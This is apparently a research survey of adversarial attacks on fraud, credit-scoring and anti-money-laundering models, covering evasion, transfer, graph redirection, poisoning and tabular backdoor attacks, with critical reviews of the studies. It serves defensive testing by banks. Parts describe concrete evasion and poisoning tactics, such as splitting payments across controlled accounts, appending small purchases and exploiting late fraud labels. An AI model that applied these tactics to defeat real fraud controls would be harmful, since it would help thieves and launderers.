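Partial knowledge brought no consistent gain, but the surrogates differed in more than their data and features. The one trained on the bank's own data had 500 trees with a maximum depth of 8, while the one trained on the older data had 200 trees with a maximum depth of 14. The attackers also submitted different shares of their planned payments. Giving every attacker the same kind of surrogate and the same number of submissions would isolate the value of the knowledge.

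The white-box attacker escaped detection entirely but stole less in scenario 3 than the black-box attacker. Because the researchers set the attack to avoid every alert, it submitted only 32% of the planned payments. In principle, an attacker with full knowledge can do at least as much damage as one without it, since they can ignore what they know. The white-box loss in this test is not an upper limit, although Carminati and colleagues use it as one when they compare the random forest with logistic regression. A worst-case test should measure the largest loss an attacker can cause, including with attacks that risk an alert.

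The number of simultaneous attacks may also have affected the results. The newer dataset averages about 94,000 transfers a month, so staff who can inspect 1% of them can check about 940. In the black-box test of scenario 3, the thieves submitted about 1,115 frauds. If February was an average month, staff would have missed some of these even with a perfect ranking. A lone thief might be easier to catch because analysts would have fewer frauds to inspect.

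Carminati and colleagues acknowledge that both datasets come from one bank, so the study doesn't show how well a surrogate trained on another bank's customers would work. The attack uses features computed from customers' histories. Lunghi and colleagues point out in *FRAUD-RLA* that many card systems also compute features for each shop terminal, and that an attacker would have to control the terminal to influence them in the same way.

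### Altering a rejected record

Other methods start with a record the model has rejected and change its fields until the model accepts it. Cartella and colleagues at Sony assume the attacker has the training data but does not know the type of model. They publish detailed results only for German Credit, a set of 1,000 loan applications, 700 of them accepted, so most of their evidence concerns loans.

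The researchers' XGBoost model rejected any application with a risk score above 0.192. They attacked the 82 bad applications in the test set that it correctly rejected. All three attacks failed on every application when the software used its default cut-off of 0.5, but succeeded on every one when it used the model's real cut-off. Many of the altered values were impossible, such as a yes-or-no field with a value between 0 and 1. The share was 87% for HopSkipJump, 48% for Boundary Attack, which starts from an accepted record and moves towards the rejected one, and 2% for ZOO. All three attacks still succeeded on every application after the researchers made the software round values in whole-number fields, keep exactly one option in each category and remove negative values where they made no sense.

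Next, they added the custom distance that gives more weight to the fields reviewers usually check. If v is a field's importance to the model, from 0 to 1, and α and β are constants that the tester chooses, each change has the weight

α + βv for a field that reviewers check

β(1 − v) for a field that they do not check

When α and β are both 0.5 and the importance is 0.8, the weight is 0.9 for a checked field and 0.1 for an unchecked one. Boundary Attack initially altered about seven of the ten checked fields per application. The custom distance, which matters most where people read the applications, reduced this to fewer than three but made much less difference to the other two attacks.

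Finally, the researchers locked four fields, including age and credit history, and the success rate remained 100%. In one example, changing only the status of the applicant's checking account lowered the risk score from 0.275 to 0.127. The researchers treated this field as editable, but a lender may be able to look up the account in its own records. The altered applications have permitted values in each field, but whether a real applicant could make the same changes depends on what the lender verifies.

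The 100% success rate comes from attacks that could query the target model as often as needed. Cartella and colleagues used a surrogate to attack a confidential system in live use, and their success rate was much lower. Of the 44 altered frauds they submitted, 35 received a lower risk score than the originals, but the system automatically accepted only 6, or 13.6%. With so few attempts, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 5% to 27%. They suggest aiming for a lower score on the surrogate to leave a margin for error, much as the Milan attacker can use a stricter cut-off. They do not describe the system or the fields they changed, so nobody outside the company can judge how realistic the 44 records were.

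### Transfer between models

An attacker who lacks labelled frauds may still be able to build a surrogate through semi-supervised learning, which trains a model on a few labelled records and many unlabelled ones. *Black-Box Attack-Based Security Evaluation Framework for Credit Card Fraud Detection Models* (2023) combines this technique with a transfer attack. On two real datasets, the attack left six supervised models largely unable to identify fraud. It had less effect on two unsupervised models, which learn without fraud labels.

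One possible reason is that an unsupervised model looks for unusual payments, so a record designed to cross the boundary between known frauds and genuine payments may still stand out. This does not make unsupervised models the better choice, because if a model catches few frauds to begin with, its detection rate cannot fall much under attack. The active-learning system in the Milan study, which included an unsupervised part, caught every black-box attack in scenario 1 but only 36% in scenario 3. A bank that wants to use the framework should first check that its altered records correspond to payments somebody could make, since a transfer rate alone does not show this.

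A newer experiment in *Foe for Fraud*, by Fok, Zeng and colleagues (2025), shows the problem clearly. They had full access to a logistic regression model trained on the European card data and used FGSM to alter the frauds in its test set. The model's recall fell from 92% to 56%. They then tested the 36 records that had evaded the model on a random forest trained on the same data, and 34 of them evaded it too.

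This transfer rate of 94% is far above the 16.1% in the Milan group's gradient test, but it is weak evidence about real fraud. Fok and colleagues shifted every column by 2.2, including the 28 anonymised ones, which a thief cannot set and an outsider cannot check for validity. In one record, a column moved from −0.15 to −2.35. A change this large might make the forest misclassify payments even if it were not based on the gradient, and the experiment did not test random changes of the same size for comparison.

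FGSM moves every column by the same number, so the small changes to time and amount do not support Fok and colleagues' inference that the attack targets the abstract columns. A shift of 2.2 is tiny for a time of 48,884 seconds but takes 11% off a payment of 19.73. The forest's baseline figures also conflict. Fok and colleagues report a precision of 1.00 and a recall of 0.95, but their table of the forest's decisions implies that these two values are swapped.

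### Learning from accepted and declined payments

Lunghi and colleagues' FRAUD-RLA attack needs no stolen dataset or payment history. It uses reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and reward. For each stolen card, the program receives any card details the fraudster knows and proposes values for the fields the fraudster controls. It gets a reward of 1 if the detector accepts the payment and 0 if not, then adjusts its next proposals. It also learns which values belong together, since an amount that is plausible at a luxury shop would be odd elsewhere.

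As a baseline, the researchers used mimicry, which copies the general pattern of genuine payments. The mimicry attacker sees 1,000 or more unlabelled payments in advance but learns nothing from refusals. The table compares the two attacks on simulated card payments and on the European card data. In the simulated data, the fraudster controls only the payment's own fields and does not know the aggregated features. In the European data, the researchers randomly made a quarter of the columns fixed but known to the fraudster, and half unknown. The FRAUD-RLA columns give the average share of payments accepted since the first attempt.

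| Data and detector | Ordinary frauds missed | Best mimicry | FRAUD-RLA, first 300 | First 1,000 | First 4,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, random forest | 18% | 26% | 24% | 25% | 28% |
| Simulated, neural network | 19% | 33% | 80% | 93% | 97% |
| European, random forest | 9% | 34% | 46% | 57% | 64% |
| European, neural network | 10% | 26% | 88% | 94% | 96% |

The two detectors missed similar shares of ordinary fraud, but the neural network was far easier to deceive. Testing only on ordinary fraud would have hidden this difference. The Milan neural network also let through more payments than the random forest in every black-box scenario.

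The first row is the most relevant to a bank that uses a random forest, because the simulated fields keep their meaning and the fraudster controls only those that a payer could set. After 4,000 attempts, FRAUD-RLA had done barely better than mimicry. When the researchers let it control the aggregated features as well, its average success against the same forest rose to 75%, and its rate over the last 3,000 attempts must have been about 88%. Most of that success depended on control that a fraudster would not have. The European results show how the attack performs with hidden columns, but a fraudster could not produce those records either.

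The set-up differs from a live card system in several other ways. The researchers balanced the data so that half the payments were frauds. At the resulting cut-off, both detectors wrongly flagged about 4% of genuine payments in the simulated data, too many for a bank that can review only 1%. Such a bank would need a stricter cut-off and would miss more frauds, so the attack might do better in practice than the first row shows. But the attack received an immediate, reliable answer to every payment, which a real fraudster does not get. The tests also left out fields with fixed categories, such as the type of shop. Lunghi and colleagues state that FRAUD-RLA is not ready for use against a real system for reasons like these.

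The number of attempts matters as much as the final success rate. At a 24% success rate, 228 of the first 300 payments against the random forest are refused, and each refusal could lose the fraudster a card. A bank could run the same kind of learner against a copy of its full decision process, including card blocks and delayed reviews, and measure the money stolen per card used. The test should start with a few dozen cards, because far fewer criminals could carry out an attack that becomes profitable only after thousands of attempts.

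## Testing models that read payment histories and payment networks

The detectors tested so far score one row of features at a time. Some neural networks instead read a customer's transactions in order, and graph neural networks (GNNs) read a whole network of accounts linked by payments. An attacker influences both kinds of model by making payments or sending them to different accounts, so a test on them could be more realistic than one that edits a table. But several studies give the attacker powers that no customer has, such as rewriting last month's purchases.

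### Treating purchases as words

In *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Models for Financial Transaction Records*, Fursov, Morozov and colleagues (2021) attacked neural networks trained on customer records from three financial institutions. Each transaction has an amount and a merchant category code, which gives the type of business, such as a pharmacy or a cash machine. The networks process the code as a token, the unit that a language model uses for a word or part of one. The researchers also sorted the amounts into 100 bands to make them tokens too.

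Two of these networks predicted a customer's age group, one predicted whether a customer would leave the bank, one predicted loan default, and none detected fraud. Only the loan model has an obvious adversary, since few people have a reason to make a bank misjudge their age.

The target models were trained on 65% of the data and the surrogates on the other 35%. The attacker therefore never saw the target's training records but had thousands of labelled histories from the same institution, which an outsider would struggle to get.

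Merchant codes are categories, such as pharmacy or cash machine, so an attack can't change one by a small ε. The gradient attack instead changes the code's embedding, the list of numbers that represents it in the network. It shifts the embedding in the direction that makes the surrogate less confident of the right answer, then picks the real code whose embedding is closest to the shifted one. The other main attack, Sampling Fool, uses a language model trained on transaction histories. It hides some transactions at random, samples plausible replacements for them, and keeps the version that most misleads the surrogate.

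Both attacks can replace transactions anywhere in the history or append new ones at the end. Appending is the realistic version, because customers can't change past purchases. The table gives the results for appended transactions when the target and surrogate were both GRUs, the type of network used earlier to predict engine life.

| Prediction task | Accuracy before attack | Sampling: transactions added | Sampling: predictions changed | Gradient: transactions added | Gradient: predictions changed |
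|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age group, first dataset | 56% | 2 | 55% | 4 | 53% |
| Age group, second dataset | 66% | 2 | 88% | 4 | 81% |
| Customer leaving | 67% | 2 | 45% | 4 | 54% |
| Loan default | 86% | 6 | 27% | 6 | 56% |

Fursov and colleagues claim that changing an average of two transactions or fewer deceives a model at least 80% of the time. In these black-box tests, only the 88% on the second age dataset supports the claim. Even that figure is doubtful, because the paper's figure for the share of changed predictions per added transaction, 0.39, implies 78%. The claim fits the white-box tests better, in which the gradient attack changed at least 99% of the age predictions by replacing about 2.5 transactions per customer.

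The table also counts changes in both directions, like the FraudBench totals, and has no row for random purchases. A model that is right only 56% of the time may change its answer after almost any new transaction, and the researchers found borderline cases the easiest to attack. *FRAUDability*, which tests an actual fraud detector, includes a random baseline. It compares a thief who picks random values for a hijacked account with one who uses a neural network to forecast the customer's next amount and pays that amount.

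A surrogate of a different type gave mixed results. When the surrogate was a convolutional network and the target was an LSTM (a relative of the GRU), the appended gradient attack changed 70% of predictions on the first age dataset, up from 53%, but only 20% on the second, down from 81%. A tester should therefore try several kinds of surrogate before concluding that a model is hard to attack.

### Which attack survived the defences

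One defence was adversarial training. On the second age dataset, about 15,000 altered histories were enough to make the network resist most of the attacks. Sampling Fool still worked, though less well.

The other defence was a separate network trained to tell altered histories from real ones. It was 97% to 100% accurate on histories with appended transactions. On histories where Sampling Fool had replaced transactions, its accuracy was between 42% and 66%, where guessing gives 50%. It was also only 49% accurate on the first age dataset when the gradient attack replaced transactions.

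Sampling Fool appears to have survived because the purchases it inserted were ordinary. In the first age dataset, 80% of the codes it inserted already occurred in the customer's history, compared with 11% for the appended gradient attack, which repeatedly used a small set of unusual codes. However, Sampling Fool replaced between 5 and 15 past transactions per customer on average, which a customer could not do without help from somebody with access to the bank's records.

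That is encouraging for the bank, but the tests did not include an adaptive attacker who knew about the detector and chose appended purchases to get past it. The detector's accuracy was also measured on data in which half the histories were altered. If only 100 customers in 100,000 attack the model, and the detector is right 99% of the time about attackers and honest customers alike, it catches 99 attackers but also flags 999 honest customers. Only 9% of the customers it flags are attackers.

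### An attack-and-defence competition

Two years later, a competition pitted attackers against defenders. *Designing an attack-defense game* (Zaytsev, Kovaleva and colleagues, 2023) describes the rules and results. The task was again to predict loan default, this time from 300 transactions per customer. Attackers could change up to ten of each customer's transactions, and each new amount had to lie within the usual range for its merchant code.

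The scores are areas under the ROC curve (ROC AUC), where 0.5 is a random ranking and anything lower means the model tends to rank good borrowers as riskier than bad ones. Attackers with full access to a GRU lowered its score from about 0.70 to 0.25 in about two weeks. When the ten best attackers then attacked the ten best defenders' models without seeing them, scores fell by only about 0.05 on average.

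After the competition, the researchers tested the leading methods more systematically. The attacks in the last two columns below try about 1,000 possible substitutions at each of ten steps and keep the most damaging. They use different models to guide this search.

| Defended model | No attack | Ten random changes | Search guided by the GRU | Search guided by boosted trees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
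| GRU | 0.704 | 0.701 | 0.396 | 0.692 |
| GRU, averaged over nine random samples of the history | 0.713 | 0.719 | 0.705 | 0.711 |
| One boosted-tree model | 0.742 | 0.727 | 0.719 | 0.378 |
| Five boosted-tree models | 0.752 | 0.746 | 0.747 | 0.535 |
| Boosted-tree models with a filter | 0.753 | 0.746 | 0.756 | 0.716 |

The main lesson for attackers was that a surrogate has to resemble the target. A search guided by the GRU ruined the GRU but lowered the boosted trees' score by a few hundredths at most, and a search guided by the boosted trees likewise did little damage to the GRU. Zaytsev and colleagues conclude that the most effective defence is to keep the model secret, but their results show that this defence is fragile, since a leaked model lasted two weeks.

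The defenders' best method was a filter, a boosted-tree model that removes suspicious transactions before the main models score the customer. The filter learned from examples of the attacks, and none of the searches in the table optimised its attacks against the filtered system. The filter's score of 0.716 therefore measures performance against attackers who didn't know about the defence. A bank that adopts such a filter should repeat the search with it in place.

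The winning team also used three models that ignored every feature an attacker could change. A model restricted to the remaining features performed worse than an ordinary boosted-tree model, scoring 0.688 on one half of the test data and 0.631 on the other, compared with 0.742 and 0.728.

The competition made the attackers stronger than real loan applicants. The attackers could replace old transactions, and they earned points both for making defaulters look safe and for making good borrowers look risky. A lender could rerun the experiment by only adding transactions, and only to the histories of customers who later defaulted.

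### How added payments change an account's score

A GNN gives every account a list of numbers and updates it using the accounts it trades with. In one common design, each payment carries a message calculated from the sender's numbers and the payment's own details, and the receiving account adds the messages up:

new value = f((1 + c) × old value + sum of incoming messages)

Here f is a small neural network and c is a number the model learns. Repeating the update brings in more distant accounts, so after two rounds an account's value also depends on the accounts that paid its payers.

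Take an invented model that does this once and looks only at how old the sending accounts are. It calculates

z = 0.8 × (payments from new accounts) − 0.5 × (payments from older accounts) − 1

and converts z to a probability of laundering, 1 / (1 + e^(−z)). Account M has received five payments of €1,900 from new accounts and one of €500 from an older account. That gives z = 4 − 0.5 − 1 = 2.5, or 92%.

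Now the launderer sends M six payments of €10 from two older accounts. The number of payments from older accounts rises from 1 to 7, z falls to −0.5, and the probability falls to 38%. The launderer still owns the €60, and the suspicious payments remain in the network unchanged.

How much the launderer must do to lower the probability depends on how the model combines payments. If it counted each sender once, the same six payments would add only two to the count, and the probability would fall to 82%. Reaching 38% would take six older accounts. If the model used the share of money from new accounts, that share would fall only from 95.0% to 94.4%, and the launderer would have to send €9,000 from older accounts to bring it down to 50%.

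The added payments may also raise the scores of the two older accounts, because many network models pass messages in both directions and those accounts now receive information from M. A test should therefore check all the accounts the attacker controls, including these two.

### Redirecting payments in a multigraph

A multigraph is a network that keeps repeated payments between the same two accounts separate. In *Towards Adversarially Robust Multigraph Neural Networks for Financial Crime Analysis*, Heijmans, Bilgi and colleagues (2026) developed a white-box attack on models that read multigraphs. The attack redirects existing payments to other receivers and leaves the sender, amount and time unchanged. It does not add or remove transactions, although the paper's introduction mentions doing both.

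A payment goes either to one account or to another, so a gradient attack cannot change the recipient in small steps. Earlier attacks on networks solved this by using a table with one entry for each pair of accounts, but this merges repeated payments between the same pair. Heijmans and colleagues instead use an incidence matrix, with a row for each account and a column for each payment. In each column, the sender's entry is −1, the receiver's is 1 and all others are 0.

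The attack then lets a payment go partly to several accounts. Let p be the probability of redirecting the payment and q a new receiver's share of that probability. The original receiver's entry becomes 1 − p, and each possible new receiver gets p × q. With p = 0.4 and two candidates with shares of 75% and 25%, the entries are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The model can process a network with these fractional entries, and its gradient shows which small shift between receivers would hurt detection most. After each step, the software scales down the redirection probabilities if their total exceeds the number of payments the attacker may redirect. Finally, the software draws 25 or 50 ordinary networks from these probabilities and keeps the most damaging one. For large networks, it works on a limited block of payments and receivers at a time to save memory.

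To make the attack less conspicuous, the researchers added a penalty for changing the number of two-account cycles (A pays B and B pays A) or three-account cycles (A pays B, B pays C and C pays A) in the whole network. These cycles are common in laundering, so a bank might monitor them. The researchers tested the penalty on artificial networks of 8,192 accounts and about 49,000 payments, in which the model had to recognise 11 patterns.

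Redirecting 10% of the payments lowered the average PR-AUC from 99% to 79.5% without the penalty and to 80.4% with a small one. The small penalty kept cycle counts nearly normal and weakened the attack by less than one percentage point, so an alarm based on those counts alone would add little protection. Other statistics might still reveal the attack. Adversarial training raised PR-AUC under attack to about 88%, and training with 0.5% of payments redirected worked almost as well as training with 10%.

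### A launderer's share of the network

The more relevant tests use simulated bank data from IBM. The smaller dataset with the higher crime rate has 515,088 accounts and about 5.1 million payments, of which 0.1% are illicit. The attacker may redirect only illicit payments, and only to "criminal accounts", which send or receive at least one illicit payment. These tests do not use the cycle penalty.

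Redirecting half of the illicit payments cut PR-AUC by up to a fifth of its original value. Random redirection under the same rules did much less damage. When 5% or less were redirected, the loss stayed below 5%, so a launderer who changes only a few payments gains little. The effect also depends on the model. With half redirected, a second design lost about 3% on the dataset with more crime and 24% on the one with less.

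Heijmans and colleagues then trained the first model on attacks that redirected 20% of the illicit payments. When attacks redirected 50%, this model's performance fell about as much as the undefended model's did under random redirection. Its performance without an attack changed by at most 1.3 percentage points. That is a good result for a defence that takes few resources, but they tested it only against the attack used in training and trained only one model per dataset.

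In a separate test, the attacker could redirect any payment in the bank, including those between innocent customers, which no real attacker could do. Redirecting 10% of payments cut PR-AUC by 39% to 70% across four datasets. Redirecting payments at random cut it by 19% to 64%, so the drop reflects the size of the disruption more than the attack itself. Adversarial training against this unrealistic attacker lowered ordinary performance by 2.0 to 6.5 percentage points.

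Even the restricted threat model is generous to the attacker in some respects. It treats all the criminals in the data as one organisation. Receiving an illicit payment also doesn't prove that the launderer controls the account. The rules don't require the money to arrive where it is needed. If the attack diverts €5,000 from account B to account C, B may no longer have the funds for its next payment. A tester could add a balance check and require that the money still reaches its final destination.

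Simulated crime may make detection look too easy. According to *TransXion* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), many synthetic datasets generate laundering from a fixed set of templates, so a model may score well by recognising the templates. The paper's dataset is built from real illicit patterns, which software edits by adding intermediaries, splitting or merging accounts, and adjusting amounts or times. A monitoring model scores each version, and the software favours edits that lower the score. Detectors did substantially worse on this dataset than on widely used ones. It is therefore a useful second test for the hardened multigraph models, although its customers are also simulated and its edits reflect the weaknesses of one monitoring model.

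### Fraud gangs that add accounts

A gang can also add new members to the network. Choi, Kim and Whang (2024), in *Unveiling the Threat of Fraud Gangs to Graph Neural Networks*, simulated gangs that hide several frauds at once by adding new points and linking them to existing ones. Their attack, MonTi, creates all the new points together and sets the number of links for each, whereas earlier methods added points one by one with a fixed number of links.

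The data covered fake news, spam reviews and medical insurance claims, but no payments. The attacker knew the whole network and some of the labels, but not the target model, and used a simple GNN as a surrogate. The table shows the share of the gangs' frauds that three specialised detectors missed before and after the attack.

| Data | CARE-GNN | PC-GNN | GAGA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake news | 48% → 88% | 56% → 89% | 22% → 41% |
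| Spam reviews | 30% → 56% | 59% → 94% | 28% → 30% |
| Insurance claims | 16% → 19% | 16% → 20% | 16% → 27% |

The attack did the least damage to two of the detectors on insurance claims, which are the closest of the three to financial fraud. This may be partly because the attacker could add far fewer links there. GAGA, which sorts an account's neighbours into groups before combining them, withstood the attack best on news and reviews but worst on insurance, so no detector was the most robust on all three.

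The attack helped large gangs more than small ones. In the fake-news data, it raised CARE-GNN's miss rate from 48% to 59% for the smallest gangs and from 55% to 99% for the largest. Choi and colleagues interpreted this as a particular vulnerability to large groups. However, they measured a gang's size by counting its frauds plus everything directly linked to them, and gangs with a larger count were allowed to add more points to the network, up to a limit. Giving gangs of every size the same number of additions would separate the effect of size from the effect of adding more points.

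Testers need to scrutinise links as closely as aggregated features. In the fake-news network, two articles are linked when several users share both, so a gang can create a link only by controlling or persuading those users. In a payment network, a gang can send money to an innocent customer but can't make that customer send money back. Choi and colleagues used networks whose links have no direction, which can't represent this difference. They suggested adversarial training and detectors that look for suspicious groups as defences, but did not test either.

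### What the attacks would cost

Studies usually set the attacker's budget as a number of changed tokens or links, which is a poor guide to whether a criminal would have the resources to make those changes. The table converts these budgets into resources as far as the studies allow.

| Attack | What the attacker changes | Money | Accounts or records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appending purchases (Fursov and colleagues) | 1 to 6 new transactions | As little as 300 in the dataset's currency | The customer's own account |
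| Competition attack (Zaytsev and colleagues) | 10 of 300 transactions | Normal amounts for each type of merchant | The customer's own account, including its past |
| Redirecting half of the illicit payments (Heijmans and colleagues) | About 805 payments | The full value of those payments, kept among criminals | Up to 6,357 criminal accounts |
| Redirecting 10% of all payments (Heijmans and colleagues) | About 86,000 payments | Mostly other people's money | Any account in the bank |
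| Gang attack on insurance claims (Choi and colleagues) | About 130 new links | Not measured | About 19 false claims to hide 5 or 6 |
| Gang attack on fake news (Choi and colleagues) | About 2,360 new links | Not measured | About 52 false articles to hide 12 |

Appending purchases is by far the cheapest attack. Fursov and colleagues varied the spending limit from 300 to 100,000 and found no clear effect on the attack's success, because the network relied mainly on merchant codes. With a limit of 300, one added purchase changed 91% of the age predictions. This result probably assumes an attacker who knows the model, because it is much closer to their white-box results than to the 53% in the black-box test with four added purchases. A lender can check its model for this weakness by adding one small purchase of each merchant type to a sample of histories and recording how far the default score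 moves.

Attacks on models that read payment networks are limited mainly by how many accounts the attacker controls. Criminals already split payments to stay below reporting limits, but each additional account needs an owner who passes the identity check, and an account with no history may itself look suspicious. A bank could start by simulating one launderer who controls 5 accounts, then 20, then 100, and who can make only payments those accounts could fund. For each number of accounts, it should record how much illicit money gets through before the first alert and how many of the accounts it then discovers. If moving €10,000 undetected takes 100 accounts and exposes 60 of them, the launderer probably loses too many accounts for the attack to be worth repeating.

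## Checking whether training data can be poisoned

When a detector accepts a fraudulent payment and nobody disputes it, the bank labels the payment as genuine and trains the next version of the model on it. An attacker can therefore poison the training data without access to the bank's database or control over its labels.

### How accepted frauds move the cut-off

Late labels open this route. A bank that retrains every two weeks uses some payments that customers have not yet had time to report.

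Suppose a detector looks only at the amount of each transfer to a new recipient. It sets its cut-off midway between the average genuine amount and the average fraudulent amount. The training data contain 100 genuine transfers averaging €400 and 20 frauds averaging €2,000, so the cut-off is €1,200. A fraudster now sends 20 transfers just below the cut-off, waits for the bank to retrain, and repeats this. For simplicity, no other payments arrive.

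| Round | Cut-off before | Frauds accepted | Average "genuine" amount after retraining | New cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | €1,200 | 20 of €1,150 | €525 | €1,263 |
| 2 | €1,263 | 20 of €1,210 | €623 | €1,311 |
| 3 | €1,311 | 20 of €1,260 | €703 | €1,351 |

After three rounds, a transfer of €1,350 passes. If customers had reported the first 20 transfers before the bank retrained, the average fraud would have fallen to €1,575 and the cut-off to €988, making the detector stricter. The outcome therefore depends on whether customers report the transfers before the bank retrains.

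The example exaggerates the fraudster's share of the data. With 10,000 genuine transfers instead of 100, the first round would raise the cut-off by only 75 cents. This is why Lunghi and colleagues doubt that fraudsters could inject enough payments to affect a production model. Their objection is weaker for flexible models such as boosted trees, which can learn a separate rule for a small group of similar payments.

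An accepted fraud also changes the customer's history. Once a helper's account has received one transfer, it is no longer a new recipient, and the next transfer looks more ordinary even if the bank never retrains the model. A poisoning test has to separate this effect from a change in the model itself.

### A two-month campaign against thirty customers

In *Fraud Detection Under Siege*, Paladini, Monti and colleagues (2023) extended the Milan group's 2020 surrogate method into a two-month campaign. They used 475,767 transfers from an Italian bank. About 1% were frauds, most of them synthetic. In each simulation, the attacker chose 30 customers at random, watched their payments through malware and submitted transfers in their names.

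The attacker starts with amounts and times that suit the customer. If the surrogate model rates a transfer as risky, the attacker lowers the amount and tries again, or gives up when the amount is too small to be worthwhile. If the bank flags a submitted transfer, it puts the account on hold and the customer counts as protected. Otherwise, the attacker waits for the bank to retrain its model, then tries to steal more.

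The three strategies differ in how fast the attacker raises amounts. The conservative attacker aims to raise them by 75% from one round to the next, with each increase capped at €2,500. The medium attacker aims for 125% with a cap of €4,000, and the greedy attacker for 175% with a cap of €5,000. The greedy attacker also adds fewer extra transfers than the other two.

Paladini and colleagues add the bank's retraining schedule to what an attacker may know. The grey-box attacker knows the schedule and the features. The black-box attacker knows neither and assumes retraining every two weeks, but has an older set of transfers from the same bank. The simulated bank retrained either weekly or every two weeks and weighted a payment t hours old by e^(−t/4,380), so one from six months ago counted 37% as much as a new one.

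The six detectors protected between 53% and 91% of the customers against black-box and grey-box attackers (55% to 91% in the paper's summary). Average losses per campaign still ranged from €41,995 (about €1,400 per customer) for a random forest facing a conservative attacker to €388,342 (about €12,900 per customer) for logistic regression facing a medium one. Protection begins only at the first alert, and the attacker can keep stealing from the remaining customers for two months. The greedy strategy earned the most in 9 of the 12 comparisons. The detectors never caught white-box attackers, who stole between €213,026 and €1,029,231.

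These losses are better evidence about long campaigns than about poisoning. The study did not include a model that the bank never retrains, so it cannot show how much retraining helped the attacker. If retraining were the main cause, its frequency should matter, but weekly and two-weekly retraining gave similar results overall. In one case, however, a white-box attacker stole nearly twice as much from the neural network when it was retrained weekly rather than every two weeks.

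The bank also stored few poisoned records. In the black-box and grey-box tests, only 0.011% to 0.024% of all transfers, or roughly 55 to 114 payments, had the wrong label. Changes in the customers' histories may therefore explain much of the success, and the amounts rose partly because the attacker's plan required it. A tester can measure the effect of retraining by running the same campaign against a frozen model, while updating the customers' histories as usual, and comparing the money stolen in the two runs.

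The simulation also assumes that customers never report fraud, although many people would notice €12,900 missing within two months. A more realistic test would draw a reporting delay for each fraud from the bank's records, then block the account and correct the labels when the report arrives.

### Training on imitation frauds

Paladini and colleagues' defence adds artificial frauds to the training data before a real attack occurs. The software copies random genuine transfers, keeping their amounts and times because a careful thief would imitate those. It changes details that a thief cannot easily copy, such as the recipient, network address and session, and recalculates the aggregated features. It then keeps only the transfers that the current model wrongly accepts, labels them as fraud and retrains the model. Some artificial frauds continue an earlier series against the same customer. Depending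 on the detector, artificial examples made up 10% to 50% of the frauds in training.

The table gives averages over the three strategies with retraining every two weeks. Each cell shows the result without the defence, then with it.

| Detector | Customers protected, black-box | Stolen, black-box (€ thousand) | Stolen, white-box (€ thousand) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active learning | 85% → 87% | 53 → 49 | 274 → 207 |
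| Logistic regression | 63% → 90% | 256 → 63 | 673 → 295 |
| Neural network | 59% → 81% | 267 → 114 | 502 → 326 |
| Random forest | 89% → 99% | 55 → 4 | 294 → 89 |
| Support vector machine | 61% → 97% | 291 → 25 | 920 → 247 |
| XGBoost | 71% → 99% | 187 → 1 | 424 → 102 |

According to the paper's introduction, losses to less informed attackers fell by 31.89% to 95.55%. In the detailed results, however, the 31.89% figure is an increase in losses for the active-learning system under one strategy, and the decreases range from 12.84% to 100%. The defence also increased false positives by 13.37% to 82.72% in detectors that already flagged 4% to 9% of genuine transfers.

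Outlier filters, which remove unusual records before training, gave no consistent benefit because the frauds imitated each customer's normal behaviour. With two such filters, the change in average losses to black-box and grey-box attackers ranged from a 32% fall to a 46% rise. Paladini and colleagues attribute these swings to the random choice of victims. If chance can move the result that far, the 6% average improvement for active learning in the black-box test is weak evidence that it helps, but the falls of more than 90% for three other detectors are convincing. Adversarial training with FGSM did not help the neural network much either, because FGSM changes the features in ways that imitation frauds do not.

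The defence works mainly by stopping the first fraud. Once one gets through, the attacker may progress faster than without the defence. In one test of the support vector machine, the defence cut the total loss by 68%, but the weekly growth in stolen money rose from 83% to 256%. White-box attackers still avoided every alert, except in one XGBoost test where they found no transfer that would pass.

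The artificial frauds also imitate only a thief who connects from another device, so a bank should test transaction hijacking separately. Paladini and colleagues assume that the original training data are clean, and they leave tests against adaptive attackers to future work.

### Backdoors in tables

The trigger for a backdoor is harder to design in a table than in an image because many columns hold categories, which have no natural order or distance. Tajalli, Koffas and Picek (2025), in *CatBack*, solve this by turning each category into a number based on how common it is:

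r = (c_max − c) / (c_max − 1)

Here c is the category's count and c_max is the count of the most common category. If 101 payments come from an app, 61 from a website and 21 from a branch, the three channels become 0, 0.4 and 0.8. Small offsets separate categories with equal counts.

The attacker can then use gradients to find one set of changes, δ, that pushes records towards the chosen class while keeping their values close to common ones. The software adds δ to a record, keeps each column within its normal range and rounds each category to the nearest real one. If δ adds €35 to the amount and 0.4 to the channel, an app payment becomes a website payment and a website payment becomes a branch payment. Because the same trigger produces different altered records, a search for one repeated combination of values could miss it.

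To plant the backdoor, the attacker applies δ to a small share of the training records and gives them all the desired label. Tajalli and colleagues' attacker can therefore edit both features and labels, which Paladini and colleagues' thief cannot do. The main tests also let the attacker read the whole training set. When the attacker could read only a tenth of it, the attack succeeded more than 99% of the time on the European card data, but between 52% and 95% of the time on two smaller datasets.

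Tajalli and colleagues tested trigger-based poisoning on five datasets and four kinds of model. With 1% of the training records poisoned, the trigger worked more than 90% of the time in most tests, and accuracy on ordinary records hardly changed. A trigger designed on a neural network also worked on XGBoost. Google's automated training service accepted data with 2% poisoned records without warning, and the trigger then worked in 97% to 100% of cases.

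The card results may overstate the backdoor's effect. When the aim was to make records look genuine, the reported success rate was often 99.86%. Frauds make up only 0.17% of this dataset, so a clean model that catches 80% of them also labels about 99.86% of all records genuine. The paper does not specify whether the researchers measured success on frauds alone. If they used all records, the figure is almost no evidence that the backdoor works. A bank should count only frauds that the model catches without the trigger and accepts with it.

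The results for the opposite attack, which makes genuine payments look fraudulent, are more informative. The attack succeeded at least 99.7% of the time with 1% of the training data poisoned, and it could help someone flood a bank with false alarms. However, that much poison would raise the share of payments labelled as fraud from 0.17% to about 1.2%, which a simple count would reveal.

The defences mostly failed, in some cases for a simple reason. Neural Cleanse looks for a class that records can enter after an unusually small change, and it raises an alarm when that class's score exceeds 2. With two classes, the sizes of the two changes are always equally far from their median, so the score is about 0.67 whatever the data contain. Most scores on the two-class datasets were about 0.67. Beatrix, which compares patterns inside the network, gave the same number in logarithmic form in most tests.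 Neither method suits a two-class fraud detector in this form, and the lack of an alarm is no evidence that a model is clean.

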